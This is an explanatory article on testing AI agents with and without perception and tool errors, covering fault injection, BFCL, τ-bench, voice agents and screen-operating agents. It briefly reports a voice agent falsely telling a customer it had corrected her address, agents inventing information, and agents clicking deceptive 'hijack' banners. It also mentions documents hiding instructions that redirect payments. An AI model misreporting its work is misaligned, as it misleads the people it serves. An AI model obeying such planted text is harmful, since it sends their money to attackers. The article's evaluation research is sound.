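# Testing AI agents in idealized environments that hide perception and tool errors

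## How an agent gets its information and what a test can leave out

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that works toward a goal by repeatedly receiving information, choosing an action and receiving the result. Agents answer customer-service calls, edit code, book travel and pay bills. An agent gets all its information through other components, such as speech recognizers, document parsers, cameras, search engines and the software tools it calls, and these components can introduce errors. Many tests that developers use to compare agents leave out these errors by supplying correct text and tools that always work, so their scores measure how well an agent decides when its information is correct.

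Suppose a company's accounts agent receives a scanned invoice for 1,860 euros. The document parser, the software that turns the image into text, misreads the 1 as a 7 and gives the agent a total of 7,860. The agent then does everything correctly. It finds the supplier on the approved list, confirms that nobody has already paid this invoice number, checks that the amount is below the limit at which a manager must sign, and calls the payment tool with the right account and 7,860 euros. The tool returns a confirmation. The company has overpaid the supplier by 6,000 euros, but the entries in the agent's log are all consistent with each other.

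### The loop and where an error enters

The true state of the world includes the paper invoice and the sum printed on it. Parsing turns part of that state into an observation, which is whatever the agent receives about the world at a given step. Here, the observation is a block of text containing 7,860. The agent uses it to decide on a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The tool changes the state, in this case by moving money, and returns a result that becomes the next observation. This confirmation only repeats the figure the agent sent, so nothing later will expose the error unless the agent looks at the image again or compares the amount with a purchase order.

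Researchers usually write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent never sees the state directly. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define the parts for tool use in *AgentRobustBench*. The hidden state $s_t$ at step $t$ holds the user's real intent, the actual code behind every tool and the health of every service. An observation function $O(o_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of each observation $o_t$ in that state. The agent picks an action $a_t$ based on the whole history of observations and actions. A transition function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ then gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function scores the action.

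In these terms, the misread invoice is a fault in the observation function. The state contains 1,860, which a perfect parser would always return, but a real parser sometimes returns 7,860. This is an upstream error because it occurs before the agent decides anything. Upstream errors include perception errors, which occur in converting sound, images, documents or sensor signals into an observation, and tool faults, such as a timeout, a missing field or a wrong value.

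Tool faults are harder to place in the formalism. Zhou and colleagues assign timeouts and server errors to the transition function, since the call did not do what it normally does. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) do much the same in *Beyond Function Calling*. They write $P_0$ for the clean transition function, under which a valid call reliably returns the documented output, and $P_h$ for the faulty one. They treat the loss $V^{\pi}_{P_0} - V^{\pi}_{P_h}$ as worth measuring alongside the clean score, where $V$ is the performance of an agent with a fixed policy $\pi$. But a payment that goes through and then times out is a fault of observation, because the state changed as intended and only the report is wrong. The agent sees the same timeout whether or not the payment went through, so it cannot tell from the timeout whether retrying would fix a failed payment or pay the supplier twice.

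### Clean tests, end-to-end tests and fault injection

A clean test runs the agent in an idealized environment, where observations are correct and tools work as documented. For the accounts agent, the tester would type the sum of 1,860 into the prompt and connect a simulated bank. The agent pays 1,860 and passes. An end-to-end test uses the agent's real perception and tools, so their errors reach the agent. The tester feeds the scan to the parser the company will use and gives the agent the output, including any mistakes. Fault injection starts from the clean test and adds chosen errors, such as changing 1,860 to 7,860, so that the tester can compare the agent's performance on the same task with and without the error.

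Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, call the usual assumption a "clean interface". Their term is broader than "clean test" is here because it also includes stable rules and a single explicit objective. To test agents without this assumption, they built a grid game in which an agent collects keys and leaves by a door while seeing only a five-by-five window of cells. In the main runs, they drew the level of observation noise, which makes the agent misread tiles, from 0 to 20%, and the chance that a move fails from 0 to 10%. They could also vary one disturbance with the others switched off.

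The errors injected into software tools look more familiar. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) gives an agent eight tools for tasks such as reading files, running commands and querying a database, and subjects it to timeouts, denied permissions, missing resources, malformed output and partial success. A timeout clears on half of all retries; the other faults persist. The denied permissions come from the real operating system rather than the injector, so a single test can include both injected and genuine faults. Tian and colleagues require every fault to be recoverable, so that the agent can still reach the correct answer by at least one route, such as a retry, a second tool or a cross-check. Without that rule, a test would penalize agents for failing impossible tasks. The invoice error is recoverable only if the agent can check it against something else, such as the original image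 or the order.

### Failures with other causes

A wrong payment can also come from a reasoning error, as when the parser correctly reports 1,860 but the agent pays it to the wrong supplier. With the misread invoice, the agent was given a false observation. The damage alone doesn't show which kind of error occurred. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) partly helps by labelling each faulty step in a run as new or inherited. When a small model dropped part of a tool's name that was in plain view, the error was new. When a model searched its memory for the start of a user's career after an earlier step had deleted that entry, the search was sensible and the failure was inherited. An inherited failure is still the agent's fault if the agent itself deleted the entry. A grader also couldn't detect the misread invoice from the log without having seen the original invoice.

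An ambiguous request is a different problem, because the information the agent has received is true but incomplete. If a manager asks the agent to pay "the invoice from the printers" when two are open, the agent can resolve the ambiguity by asking which one. Some benchmarks test this deliberately. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) describes 800 multi-turn tasks in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), with separate categories for a missing parameter and a missing function. These tasks measure whether a model notices missing information, but nothing is missing in the case of the figure 7,860.

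In a deliberate attack, someone forges the sum or hides instructions in the document to redirect the money. The parser may then read the document correctly and still pass the forged sum or hidden instructions to the agent. An attacker also looks for the error that does the most harm and changes tactics when defences change, whereas a parser's accidental errors depend on things like print quality and typeface. How well an agent handles accidental errors is therefore poor evidence of how well it resists attacks.

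### What BFCL and τ-bench assume

Two families of tests come up often in work on tool use, and both have changed enough that anyone making a claim about either needs to give the version.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measures function calling, a model's ability to call external functions with the right arguments. It scores many of these calls by their abstract syntax tree, the parsed structure of the call. LLM Reference's tracker page, *BFCL*, lists V4, from July 2025, as the current version and 12 April 2026 as the leaderboard's last update. V4 added entries for web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to PyPI's page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*.

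Most of the benchmark still gives the agent clean input. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes three offline groups with 4,441 prompts in all. The benchmark's developers wrote the "non-live" prompts and users contributed the "live" ones, so "live" does not mean that the agent uses live services. The multi-turn conversations run against simulated back-ends that keep track of state. In all three groups, the request arrives as typed text without passing through a speech recognizer or parser, so an invoice for 1,860 would appear as 1,860.

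Web search is the exception in BFCL V4. *AgenticQwen* (2026) ran that part with Google Search and a commercial service that extracts text from web pages, which exposes the model to whatever those return. LLM Reference lists a combined weight of 40% for web search and memory. Splitting that weight evenly reproduces the leaderboard's overall score of 72.38% for the model GLM-4.6 exactly, so web search appears to make up a fifth of the total. Zhou and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both class BFCL among the tests with clean conditions, but they looked at versions up to V3. Their description also fits V4, except for web search.

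The company Sierra released the other family, τ-bench (tau-bench), in June 2024. An agent serves a customer, played by a language model, under an airline's or a shop's written policy, and the score depends on whether the database ends up in the expected state. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes τ-bench's POMDP, in which the hidden state combines the database with the customer's undisclosed wishes, the database tools are deterministic, and only the customer's replies vary at random. The agent doesn't know at first what the customer wants, so τ-bench is partially observable in the full sense, but what the agent reads from the database is true.

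The successor, *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025), gave tools to the simulated customer as well as the agent, including a mock phone with an airplane-mode switch. The customer's reports follow the phone's actual state, and the paper presents this predictability as an advantage. On a real support call, the agent learns the phone's state from the customer, who may well look at the wrong icon. Simulated customers are also an idealization, which *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines by replacing them with human users while keeping the agent and the scoring the same.

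The current version is τ³-bench. Victor Barres, one of the developers, dates its release to 18 March 2026, and Sierra's *tau3-bench* page lists 375 tasks in airline, retail, telecom and banking. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes corrected tasks, a domain where agents must search 698 company documents, and a voice test with accents, background noise and compressed phone lines. In one typical failure in the voice test, the agent mishears one letter of a confirmation code and cannot authenticate the caller. The callers are synthetic, but the agent must interpret the audio itself, so the voice test is an end-to-end test of speech. The text versions of the airline, retail and telecom tasks still use clean inputs.

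*$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) is another related test, and it uses fault injection. It has a coding agent build a customer-service agent, and some tasks include planted defects in the client's software interface, such as writes that commit and then time out. The coding agents noticed failures that were explicitly signalled but missed silent ones, such as search results that continued on another page.

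### Why designers keep inputs clean

Repeatability is the most obvious reason to test agents in an idealized environment. The live web changes between runs, and a missing page can look like a model failure. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the web search tasks from the BFCL benchmark on both the live web and saved snapshots. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 24.5% live and 59.0% on snapshots, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.0% and 78.5%. In the live runs, they found dead pages, sites that blocked automated visitors, and text so full of advertising that it used up the model's token budget. They rightly warn against attributing the gaps to an unstable web alone. They built the snapshots from the benchmark's official reference sources and checked them by hand, which also changed what the models could find.

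In the same runs, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 42.8 seconds and 126,900 input tokens per task on the live web, compared with 1.7 seconds and 16,900 input tokens on snapshots. The difference matters when comparing a dozen models over thousands of tasks.

Automatic scoring needs a known right answer. A program can check a payment of 1,860 only because someone has recorded that 1,860 is correct. The designer of a clean test has that figure from the start, but with real scans, a person must first read every one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they trade realism for control. They include every policy fact somewhere and audit the records for consistency, because otherwise they could not grade the result.

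Clean inputs also help to locate a failure. If the agent pays 7,860 in an end-to-end run, either the parser or the agent may be at fault, and a second run with the correct sum shows which. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) keeps the environment and tools the same for all models so that differences in results can be attributed to the models. In Sierra's tests in the banking domain, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of tasks when it had to search for documents and 40% when the testers gave it exactly the ones it needed. Search explained some of the failures, but the model still failed 60% of tasks when it had the right documents.

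Even a clean environment does not isolate the model completely, because every score also depends on the harness, the software that prompts the model and passes its tool calls along. When Zhu and colleagues moved τ-bench's retail tasks to their own harness, GPT-4o's score fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. This reversed the models' order without any misread pages or broken tools.

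## What a score from a clean test supports

Someone choosing an agent usually wants to know how often it will succeed in use and whether it will do better than other agents. According to the argument that clean tests mislead, a score from a clean test answers neither question. The argument has three premises: inputs in use contain errors, those errors change what the agent does, and they lower some agents' performance more than others'.

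If perception and tool errors occur in use and do harm on balance, clean scores are higher than success rates in use. The ranking of agents may still be right, since the order stays the same if every agent loses, say, ten points. It changes only if a higher-scoring agent loses more than a lower-scoring one, and the difference is larger than its lead in the clean test.

### How well the premises hold

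Hardly anyone disputes that inputs contain errors. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drew its list of user and tool errors from large logs of people working with agents, and kept the kinds that were both common and harmful. The rate of errors is harder to find, because researchers who inject faults choose a rate to suit the experiment. A company has to count for itself how often its own parser misreads an invoice.

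*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on agents by comparing their scores on clean tasks and altered versions of the same tasks. It tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents uses tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law and gives partial credit. In Toolathlon, the agent operates software applications and either passes or fails. Each clean task had twelve altered versions, which removed information, added irrelevant information or inserted something false. Each alteration changed only one part of the input: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, or the tool descriptions. Every model scored lower on the altered tasks in both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative drop of 22%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a drop of 26%.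 Some of this loss comes from incomplete requests rather than upstream errors. On Toolathlon, requests that lacked a detail lowered scores more than any other alteration.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found far less damage. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on general assistant tasks and on the τ-bench airline tasks left after an audit for grading errors. When they injected API, authentication and tool-calling faults, most models kept nearly all of their clean accuracy. However, the fault probability was fairly low, at 0.2. If that means one task in five had a fault, an agent that failed all of those tasks would still keep 80% of its clean accuracy.

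The kind of fault matters too. A timeout or a refused login is obvious to an agent, but many of the alterations in AgentPerturb are not. The success rate of the model Hunyuan-3-High fell by 21.1 percentage points when Xu and colleagues gave a tool a false description, and by 5.3 points when they removed a tool altogether. Each figure comes from only 19 edits, but the difference makes sense, since an agent soon finds out that a tool is missing and may never find out that its description is false.

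Agents also differ in how much their scores drop when the tasks are altered. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean APEX-Agents tasks, but on the altered ones Hunyuan-3-High scored 54.1 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 36.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the highest clean score, fell from 88.0 to 47.0, while GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6.

### From a clean score to success in use

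Suppose a share $q$ of tasks reach the agent with correct input. Let $s$ be the agent's success rate on those tasks and $r$ its success rate on tasks with faulty input. Then

$$\text{end-to-end success} = q\,s + (1-q)\,r = s - (1-q)(s-r).$$

The second form shows that the clean score overstates success in use by the share of faulty tasks times the drop in success on those tasks. A clean test estimates $s$ but gives no information about $q$ or $r$.

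If agent A has $s = 0.90$ and $r = 0.10$, and agent B has $s = 0.85$ and $r = 0.60$, then A is slightly better than B with correct input and much worse with faulty input.

| Share of tasks with correct input ($q$) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 0.95 | 0.860 | 0.838 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.825 |
| 0.80 | 0.740 | 0.800 |

At $q = 0.8$, A succeeds on 74% of tasks and B on 80%, even though A scored higher on the clean test. A leads only when $0.05q > 0.50(1-q)$, or when $q$ is above about 0.91.

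The same arithmetic applies to average partial credit. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash led GPT-5.6-Sol by 2.5 points on clean tasks and trailed it by 33.6 on altered ones, so it would score higher overall only if more than about 93% of tasks were unaltered. The clean lead was also slight, since with 25 tasks a single task can change the average by up to four points.

A tester who also has an estimate of $q$ can use a clean score to bound an agent's end-to-end success in use, because $r$ must lie between 0 and 1. At $q = 0.8$, agent A's success must lie between 0.72 and 0.92, and agent B's between 0.68 and 0.88. These ranges overlap too much to show which agent would do better. But if A had led by more than 25 percentage points on the clean test, it would also lead in use, whatever the two values of $r$.

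Measured rankings show a similar pattern, with large differences tending to persist and narrow leads often disappearing. Wang and colleagues published scores for 25 model configurations on τ²-bench, with and without tool errors. The rank correlation between the two sets is 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order), although GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3-Max in first place when errors were added. For the ten models in AgentPerturb, the correlation is 0.98 on Toolathlon but only 0.65 on APEX-Agents, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop in rank accounts for more than half of the difference between the two orders. The leader on the clean test also lost first place in ToolMaze, a test of tool failures from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). A clean ranking is therefore reasonable evidence that a strong agent will beat a weak one, but a poor basis for choosing between two agents near the top.

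### What the formula assumes

The formula always holds if $q$, $s$ and $r$ all describe the same tasks in use. Estimating their values from tests requires assumptions.

Using the clean score for $s$ assumes that tasks with correct input are as hard as the tasks in the test, but they may be easier. A parser is more likely to misread a long, crumpled invoice than a short, crisp one, and the long invoice may also be harder for the agent to process even when every figure is right.

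The value of $r$ depends on the mix of errors. Wang and colleagues tuned the instructions of a noise-generating model to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent while leaving the tasks solvable. This works well for finding weaknesses, but it probably underestimates $r$ for ordinary use.

The comparison of A and B also assumes that both agents face the same $q$, but an agent that makes more tool calls has more chances to encounter a fault. Tian and colleagues divided the number of calls by the number of tools each task specified, and found an average ratio of 0.77 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and 0.95 for GPT-4o. $q$ is also lower for long tasks, because every observation in the task must be correct. If an agent makes 20 observations and each has an independent 99% chance of being correct, all 20 are correct in only about 82% of tasks.

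Finally, the formula treats all failures alike. An accounts agent that stops to ask about a suspicious total may score zero, the same as one that overpays by 6,000 euros.

### Is a clean score at least an upper bound?

A clean score might at least be read as the best the agent could do, so that it can only do worse in use. Tian and colleagues call the clean runs in their own experiment an "upper bound on achievable performance". Their results fit that description, since five models scored roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher on a subset of 200 tasks with the faults removed.

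In the formula, end-to-end success stays at or below $s$ only if $r$ does not exceed $s$. If errors never help the agent, $r$ cannot exceed $s$, but errors sometimes do help.

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) reports the clearest exception. Models were given a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, each of which can move only when certain others are in the right position. The agent has to work out these hidden dependencies by trying moves. In a simulated version, GPT-4o received a text description of the parts, and the experimenters reversed the reported outcome of its moves at a chosen rate. With true reports, it solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded in roughly two-thirds of trials, about 2.85 times as often.

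The likely reason is that GPT-4o tended to get stuck repeating the same sequence of moves. These loops appeared in about 80% of trials with true reports and were least common at the 40% error rate. False reports seem to have led the agent to try something else. Zenkri and Brock don't regard this as better reasoning, and they note that their models are no longer state of the art. Each error rate had only 30 trials, but this agent's score with true reports was not an upper bound on its performance on this puzzle.

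Other exceptions are small enough to be due to chance. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that moderate observation noise sometimes raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in their grid game, but they ran five episodes at each setting, so one episode changes the rate by 20 percentage points. In ToolMaze, Qwen3.5-397B solved 42.00% of clean tasks and 42.25% when tools briefly returned error messages, a difference of one task in 400. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) recorded rises of two and four percentage points for voice agents under some disturbances. Rabanser and colleagues' robustness measure would not show any such gain, because it divides accuracy under faults by clean accuracy and caps the result at 1.

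A clean score can also fail to be an upper limit on the score with faults if the two tests define success differently. When a permanent fault makes a ToolMaze task impossible to finish, Zhu and colleagues count a graceful stop as a success. An agent too weak to complete the clean version could therefore pass the faulty one by stopping gracefully.

An agent's score in a clean test is usually an upper limit on its score when perception and tool errors are present, if the tasks and scoring rule stay the same. Most of the measured exceptions are tiny. The limit no longer holds if the tasks in use are easier than those in the test.

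### The case for clean testing

The strongest argument for clean tests is that they isolate the agent's decisions. Zenkri and Brock built their simulation to separate reasoning from the variability of a physical robot, where a failure may come from the camera, the gripper or the model. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka value synthetic worlds because they give exact ground truth and let the tester study one capability at a time. For their simulated phone calls, Ray and colleagues fix a random seed that determines when noise starts and which audio drops out, and they can add accents or interruptions separately. Zhu and colleagues give every model the same prewritten fault responses, so no model gets an easier set by luck.

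An end-to-end test on a live phone line lacks this control because each agent gets a different call. As with the misread invoice, the tester also needs a clean run to tell whether a failure came from an upstream error or from the agent itself.

This is a convincing case for controlled tests, but a controlled test can include errors. All four groups add errors on purpose and keep an error-free condition for comparison. Their methods support running the same task with and without errors, which gives estimates of both $s$ and $r$.

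Removing every error also removes the agent's need to decide whether to believe its input. When a model failed a task with a faulty tool, Tian and colleagues told it what was wrong with the tool environment. Accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, recovering roughly 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost to the faults. Ten more rounds of interaction without the hint added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. The models could often work around a fault once they knew about it, so much of the loss came from their decision-making, which clean tests are supposed to isolate.

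Another defense is that $q$ will approach 1 as speech recognizers and parsers improve, bringing end-to-end success close to the clean score. This may already be nearly true for a short task with one well-scanned document. But agents are also taking on longer tasks, which lowers $q$. For agent A to keep its lead over agent B in a task with 20 independent observations, each observation would have to be correct about 99.5% of the time, or 99.9% with 100 observations. Better parsers also can't correct a policy document that is out of date, and a company choosing an agent today has to use its current parser.

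The results of Rabanser and colleagues support the view that capable agents notice obvious faults by themselves. In AgentPerturb, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3 ranked highest on a general capability index, and their average loss was less than half that of the other seven models. But the overall link between capability and robustness was weak and, with only ten models, not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on the capability index, but their relative drops on APEX-Agents were 4.4% and 46.6%.

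Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the clean version. In 27, it never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In 13, its first error was accepting a corrupted value and using it in later steps. These runs can't show how often agents notice errors, because they exclude every case in which the model noticed an error and recovered, and they come from the model with the largest drop on APEX-Agents. They do show that a model can score well on clean tasks while rarely questioning the values it receives or the conclusions it draws.

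Developers can train agents to cope with faulty input. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes training agents on a mix of clean and noisy runs and adjusting the difficulty of the noise to the gap in performance between the two. The resulting agents did better on both noisy and standard benchmarks. But capability and training can't help an agent notice an error that nothing it can see contradicts, such as a wrong but plausible invoice total.

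The last defense of clean tests is that a fault can make a task unfair. Xu and colleagues, like Tian and colleagues, therefore keep every faulty task solvable. In one of Xu's tasks, the agent's notes lack a financial ratio it needs to value a merger, but the simulated user supplies the ratio if asked.

This rule works well for comparing agents but not for predicting success in use, where some faults leave no way to recover. If unsolvable tasks also occur, an estimate of $r$ from solvable tasks alone will be too high. For example, if the misread text is the only surviving record of the invoice, the agent is not at fault for paying 7,860 euros, but the company has still overpaid by 6,000 euros.

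## Misheard speech and disturbed screens

On a phone call, an agent has to work from the customer's speech instead of text. Ray and colleagues measured how much this matters by having a simulated customer call about 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. GPT-5 passed 85% of the time by text. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI passed 31% to 51% of the time with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic audio.

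GPT-4.1 generates the simulated customer's lines, and a speech synthesizer reads them aloud in one of seven voices. The two sides exchange audio in 200-millisecond slices, so either can talk over the other. Only the agent has to interpret speech, because the simulated customer receives the agent's words as a transcript.

The "clean" audio has American accents and no noise or interruptions, but it is compressed to phone quality, and the agent has to get names and order numbers out of it. Only the text run supplies correct input, so only that run is a clean test in the sense used here. The realistic audio adds varied accents, street and indoor noise, lost audio and a customer who interrupts.

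| Tasks passed | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | Google voice, clean / realistic | OpenAI voice, clean / realistic | xAI voice, clean / realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (114 tasks) | 81% | 76% | 45% / 30% | 71% / 45% | 48% / 39% |
| Airline (50) | 83% | 53% | 28% / 30% | 48% / 40% | 46% / 36% |
| Telecom (114) | 90% | 34% | 20% / 18% | 28% / 21% | 58% / 40% |
| Average of the three | 85% | 54% | 31% / 26% | 49% / 35% | 51% / 38% |

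### How much of the gap is mishearing

The text and voice runs use different models as well as different inputs. GPT-5 can reason silently at length before it answers a typed message, while a voice model has to reply within a second or two. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason this way, and its average by text is only 3 percentage points above that of the best voice agent with clean audio, while GPT-5's is 34 points above. In telecom, xAI's voice agent beat GPT-4.1 by 58% to 34%, although hearing a request is surely no easier than reading it. The 34-point gap between GPT-5 and the best voice agent therefore combines the effect of hearing requests with that of using a different, faster model.

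Separating the two would take a run that Ray and colleagues leave to future work. The voice agents they tested process audio directly, without first transcribing it, so a tester can't replace a faulty transcript with a correct one. In an older design that chains a speech recognizer, a text model and a speech synthesizer, a tester could give the same text model the customer's exact words in one run and the recognizer's transcript in the next.

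The drop from clean to realistic audio is easier to interpret, since the same voice model attempts the same tasks in both conditions. It averages 5 points for Google's agent and 12 to 14 for xAI's and OpenAI's. In retail, Ray and colleagues ran each condition twice and found statistically significant drops of 13.2 points each for Google and xAI and 24.6 for OpenAI.

Two people also reviewed 91 failed calls and recorded the first critical error in each. Of the calls, 43 came from tasks that two text models had solved but most voice agents failed with clean audio. The other 48 came from tasks that most voice agents passed with clean audio but failed with realistic audio.

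| First critical error | Failures with clean audio | Failures with realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misheard the customer | 10 | 16 |
| Agent reasoned or acted wrongly | 13 | 16 |
| Agent invented information | 6 | 6 |
| Agent missed speech or went silent | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated customer made the error | 9 | 5 |

Mishearing was the first error in 26 of the 91 failed calls, or 29%. In the clean-audio group, where text models could solve every task, it accounted for less than a quarter of the failures. Most of the gap between text and voice performance on these tasks therefore seems to have other causes. The reviewers initially agreed on 84% of the calls and settled the rest by discussion, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. The tasks were also a selected group, so the shares may differ among voice failures in general.

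A voice agent can hear a customer well and still fail, as one did in a retail call. The customer, Mei Patel, wanted to exchange a jigsaw puzzle for an easier one and correct her address. The agent first looked up an email address she had never given, pat.doe@example.com, and found no such user. It then asked her to spell her name and zip code, got both right despite car horns and dropped audio, and found her account. It made only one of the four changes she needed. It falsely told her that it had also corrected the address on her orders, and it never exchanged the puzzle.

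When agents do mishear, the damage is often greatest at the start of the call, because they have to identify the customer before doing anything else. Ray and colleagues found that agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them letter by letter. An agent can usually detect a wrong email address, because the lookup finds no such user, and then ask again. In an example from *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a customer sends a package to fifteen Oak Street and the agent hears fifty. If both addresses exist, the order goes through with no sign of an error, as the payment of 7,860 euros did.

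### Noise, accents and interruptions

Ray and colleagues added one group of disturbances at a time to the clean retail calls to find out which part of the realistic audio hurt performance. "Noise" includes background sound, a sudden sound about once a minute, muffling and the loss of about 2% of the audio. "Turn-taking" covers interruptions, coughs, murmurs such as "mm-hmm" and remarks to someone else in the room.

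| Added to clean audio | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Accents | −1 | −11 | −18 | −10 |
| Turn-taking | −11 | −14 | +4 | −7 |
| All together | −15 | −26 | −10 | −17 |

*Change in retail tasks passed, in percentage points.*

Some of these changes are no larger than the difference between two runs in the same condition. The main results give one retail run and the significance tests pool two, so the second run's scores can be calculated. With the same clean audio, OpenAI's agent passed 71% of tasks in one run and about 64% in the other. Google's passed 45% and 39%, and xAI's 48% and 52%. The two-to-four-point effect from noise could therefore be chance for any single agent, although all three moved in the same direction. xAI's gain from interruptions is probably also due to chance.

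With clean audio, xAI's agent did slightly better than Google's, but with varied accents it passed 30% of tasks and Google's passed 44%. A company that chose between them by their clean-audio scores could therefore pick the agent that works worse for many of its callers. Ray and colleagues call the accent findings indicative, because a synthesizer produced the accents and real speakers may sound different.

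Turn-taking causes a different kind of perception error. An agent can catch every word and still misjudge whether the customer has finished speaking or is speaking to it. In the realistic calls, OpenAI's agent correctly ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs and asides. Google's left about a fifth of the customer's turns unanswered, and xAI's interrupted 84 times per 100 turns. Typed messages arrive complete and addressed to the agent, so text tests can't reveal these problems. Ray and colleagues also describe the simulated customer as more patient than real users.

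In *Text to Voice*, Laskar and colleagues studied noise alone. They converted written tool-use requests into speech, added noise and checked the tool calls that models made in response. According to Ivry and colleagues, performance changed only modestly across the noise levels tested, which fits the small effect of noise in the retail calls. But Laskar and colleagues scored the proposed calls, not whether a whole task succeeded. In a real conversation, one misheard email address can block every later step, so a modest rise in wrong tool calls could still mean a larger loss in completed tasks.

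More recent voice tests have found errors that background noise alone would not produce. Ivry and colleagues describe speech recognizers that output words nobody said when a recording was cut short, and assistants that mistook a bystander's remark for a correction by the user. In Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, a test of agents that listen and speak at once, an agent that called a tool too early could keep the old destination after the caller had corrected it. Another test, *Pardon?*, found that models able to answer spoken questions may still fail to ask for missing essential information. To measure such effects, Ivry and colleagues propose a matched pair for audio, in which the same agent receives an original recording and an altered copy. The three models in Ray and colleagues' experiment came out between December 2025 and February 2026, so newer voice agents may well score higher.

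### Disturbed screens

An agent that operates a computer or phone chooses its clicks using a screenshot, the code behind the page, or both. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven such agents on 207 tasks, each in a clean and a disturbed version. Of these tasks, 172 used saved, working copies of websites such as Amazon, the BBC and Wikipedia, and the other 35 used open-source Android apps. There were 42 kinds of disturbance, including cookie banners, tiny close buttons, slow pages, fake search bars and incoming calls. Each agent had three attempts of up to ten steps at each version, and one success counted as solving the task.

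All seven agents solved fewer tasks with disturbances. The relative drops ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus to 78.6% for AppAgent, which works on phones. Relative drops can exaggerate the differences between agents. Self-Operating Computer's success rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager's fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. Both lost 13 to 14 percentage points, but their relative drops were 16.6% and 42.9%.

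The largest drop is also based on few tasks. AppAgent and the other phone agent, Mobile-Agent-E, each solved 14 of the 35 phone tasks in the clean version. With disturbances, AppAgent solved three and Mobile-Agent-E solved nine.

Scoring an agent on the best of three attempts probably understates the harm done by disturbed pages. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of its attempts on a clean page and 30% on a disturbed one, a relative drop of 40%. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts falls from 87.5% to 65.7%, a relative drop of only 25%. Someone who runs the agent once would face the full 40% drop.

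Six of the seven agents used the same model, GPT-5.5, so the differences among them come largely from the software that shows the model the screen and carries out its actions. When only the look of the page changed, Browser-Use, which picks items from a list of page elements, had a relative drop of 41.4%. The drop was 10.1% for Self-Operating Computer, which picks a point on the screenshot, and 6.2% for OpenManus, which receives no screenshot. Wu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because the agents differ in many other ways.

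*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 152 tasks in Android apps. Without interruptions, the model completed 80.3% of the tasks when the software supplied the exact coordinates of buttons and text fields, but 45.3% when it had to work them out from the screenshot. This loss of 35 percentage points is about three times the 12 points it lost to interruptions such as low-battery warnings and app crashes when it had the coordinates. A test that includes interruptions but supplies coordinates can therefore still hide most of an agent's perception errors.

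Disturbances also lowered safety scores. Wu and colleagues listed unsafe actions and consequences for each task and scored a run as safe if it contained none of them. The score of Claude Computer Use, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 98.6% to 78.6%. The two phone agents fell from 100% to 80.0% and 54.3%. Part of this drop occurs because some disturbances are bait, such as a deceptive banner that leads to a page announcing that the agent has been hijacked, and the clean version has no such banner to click. The overall scores show that agents take bait fairly often, but the scores are weak evidence that a slow page or small type makes an agent act less safely.

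### Changed actions and ordinary variation

Wu and colleagues also measured how far disturbances changed the agents' sequences of actions. A model compares a disturbed run with a clean one and counts the steps that the agent replaced ($S$), left out ($D$) or added ($I$). The Action Difference Rate is

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{S + D + I}{N_{\text{clean}}},$$

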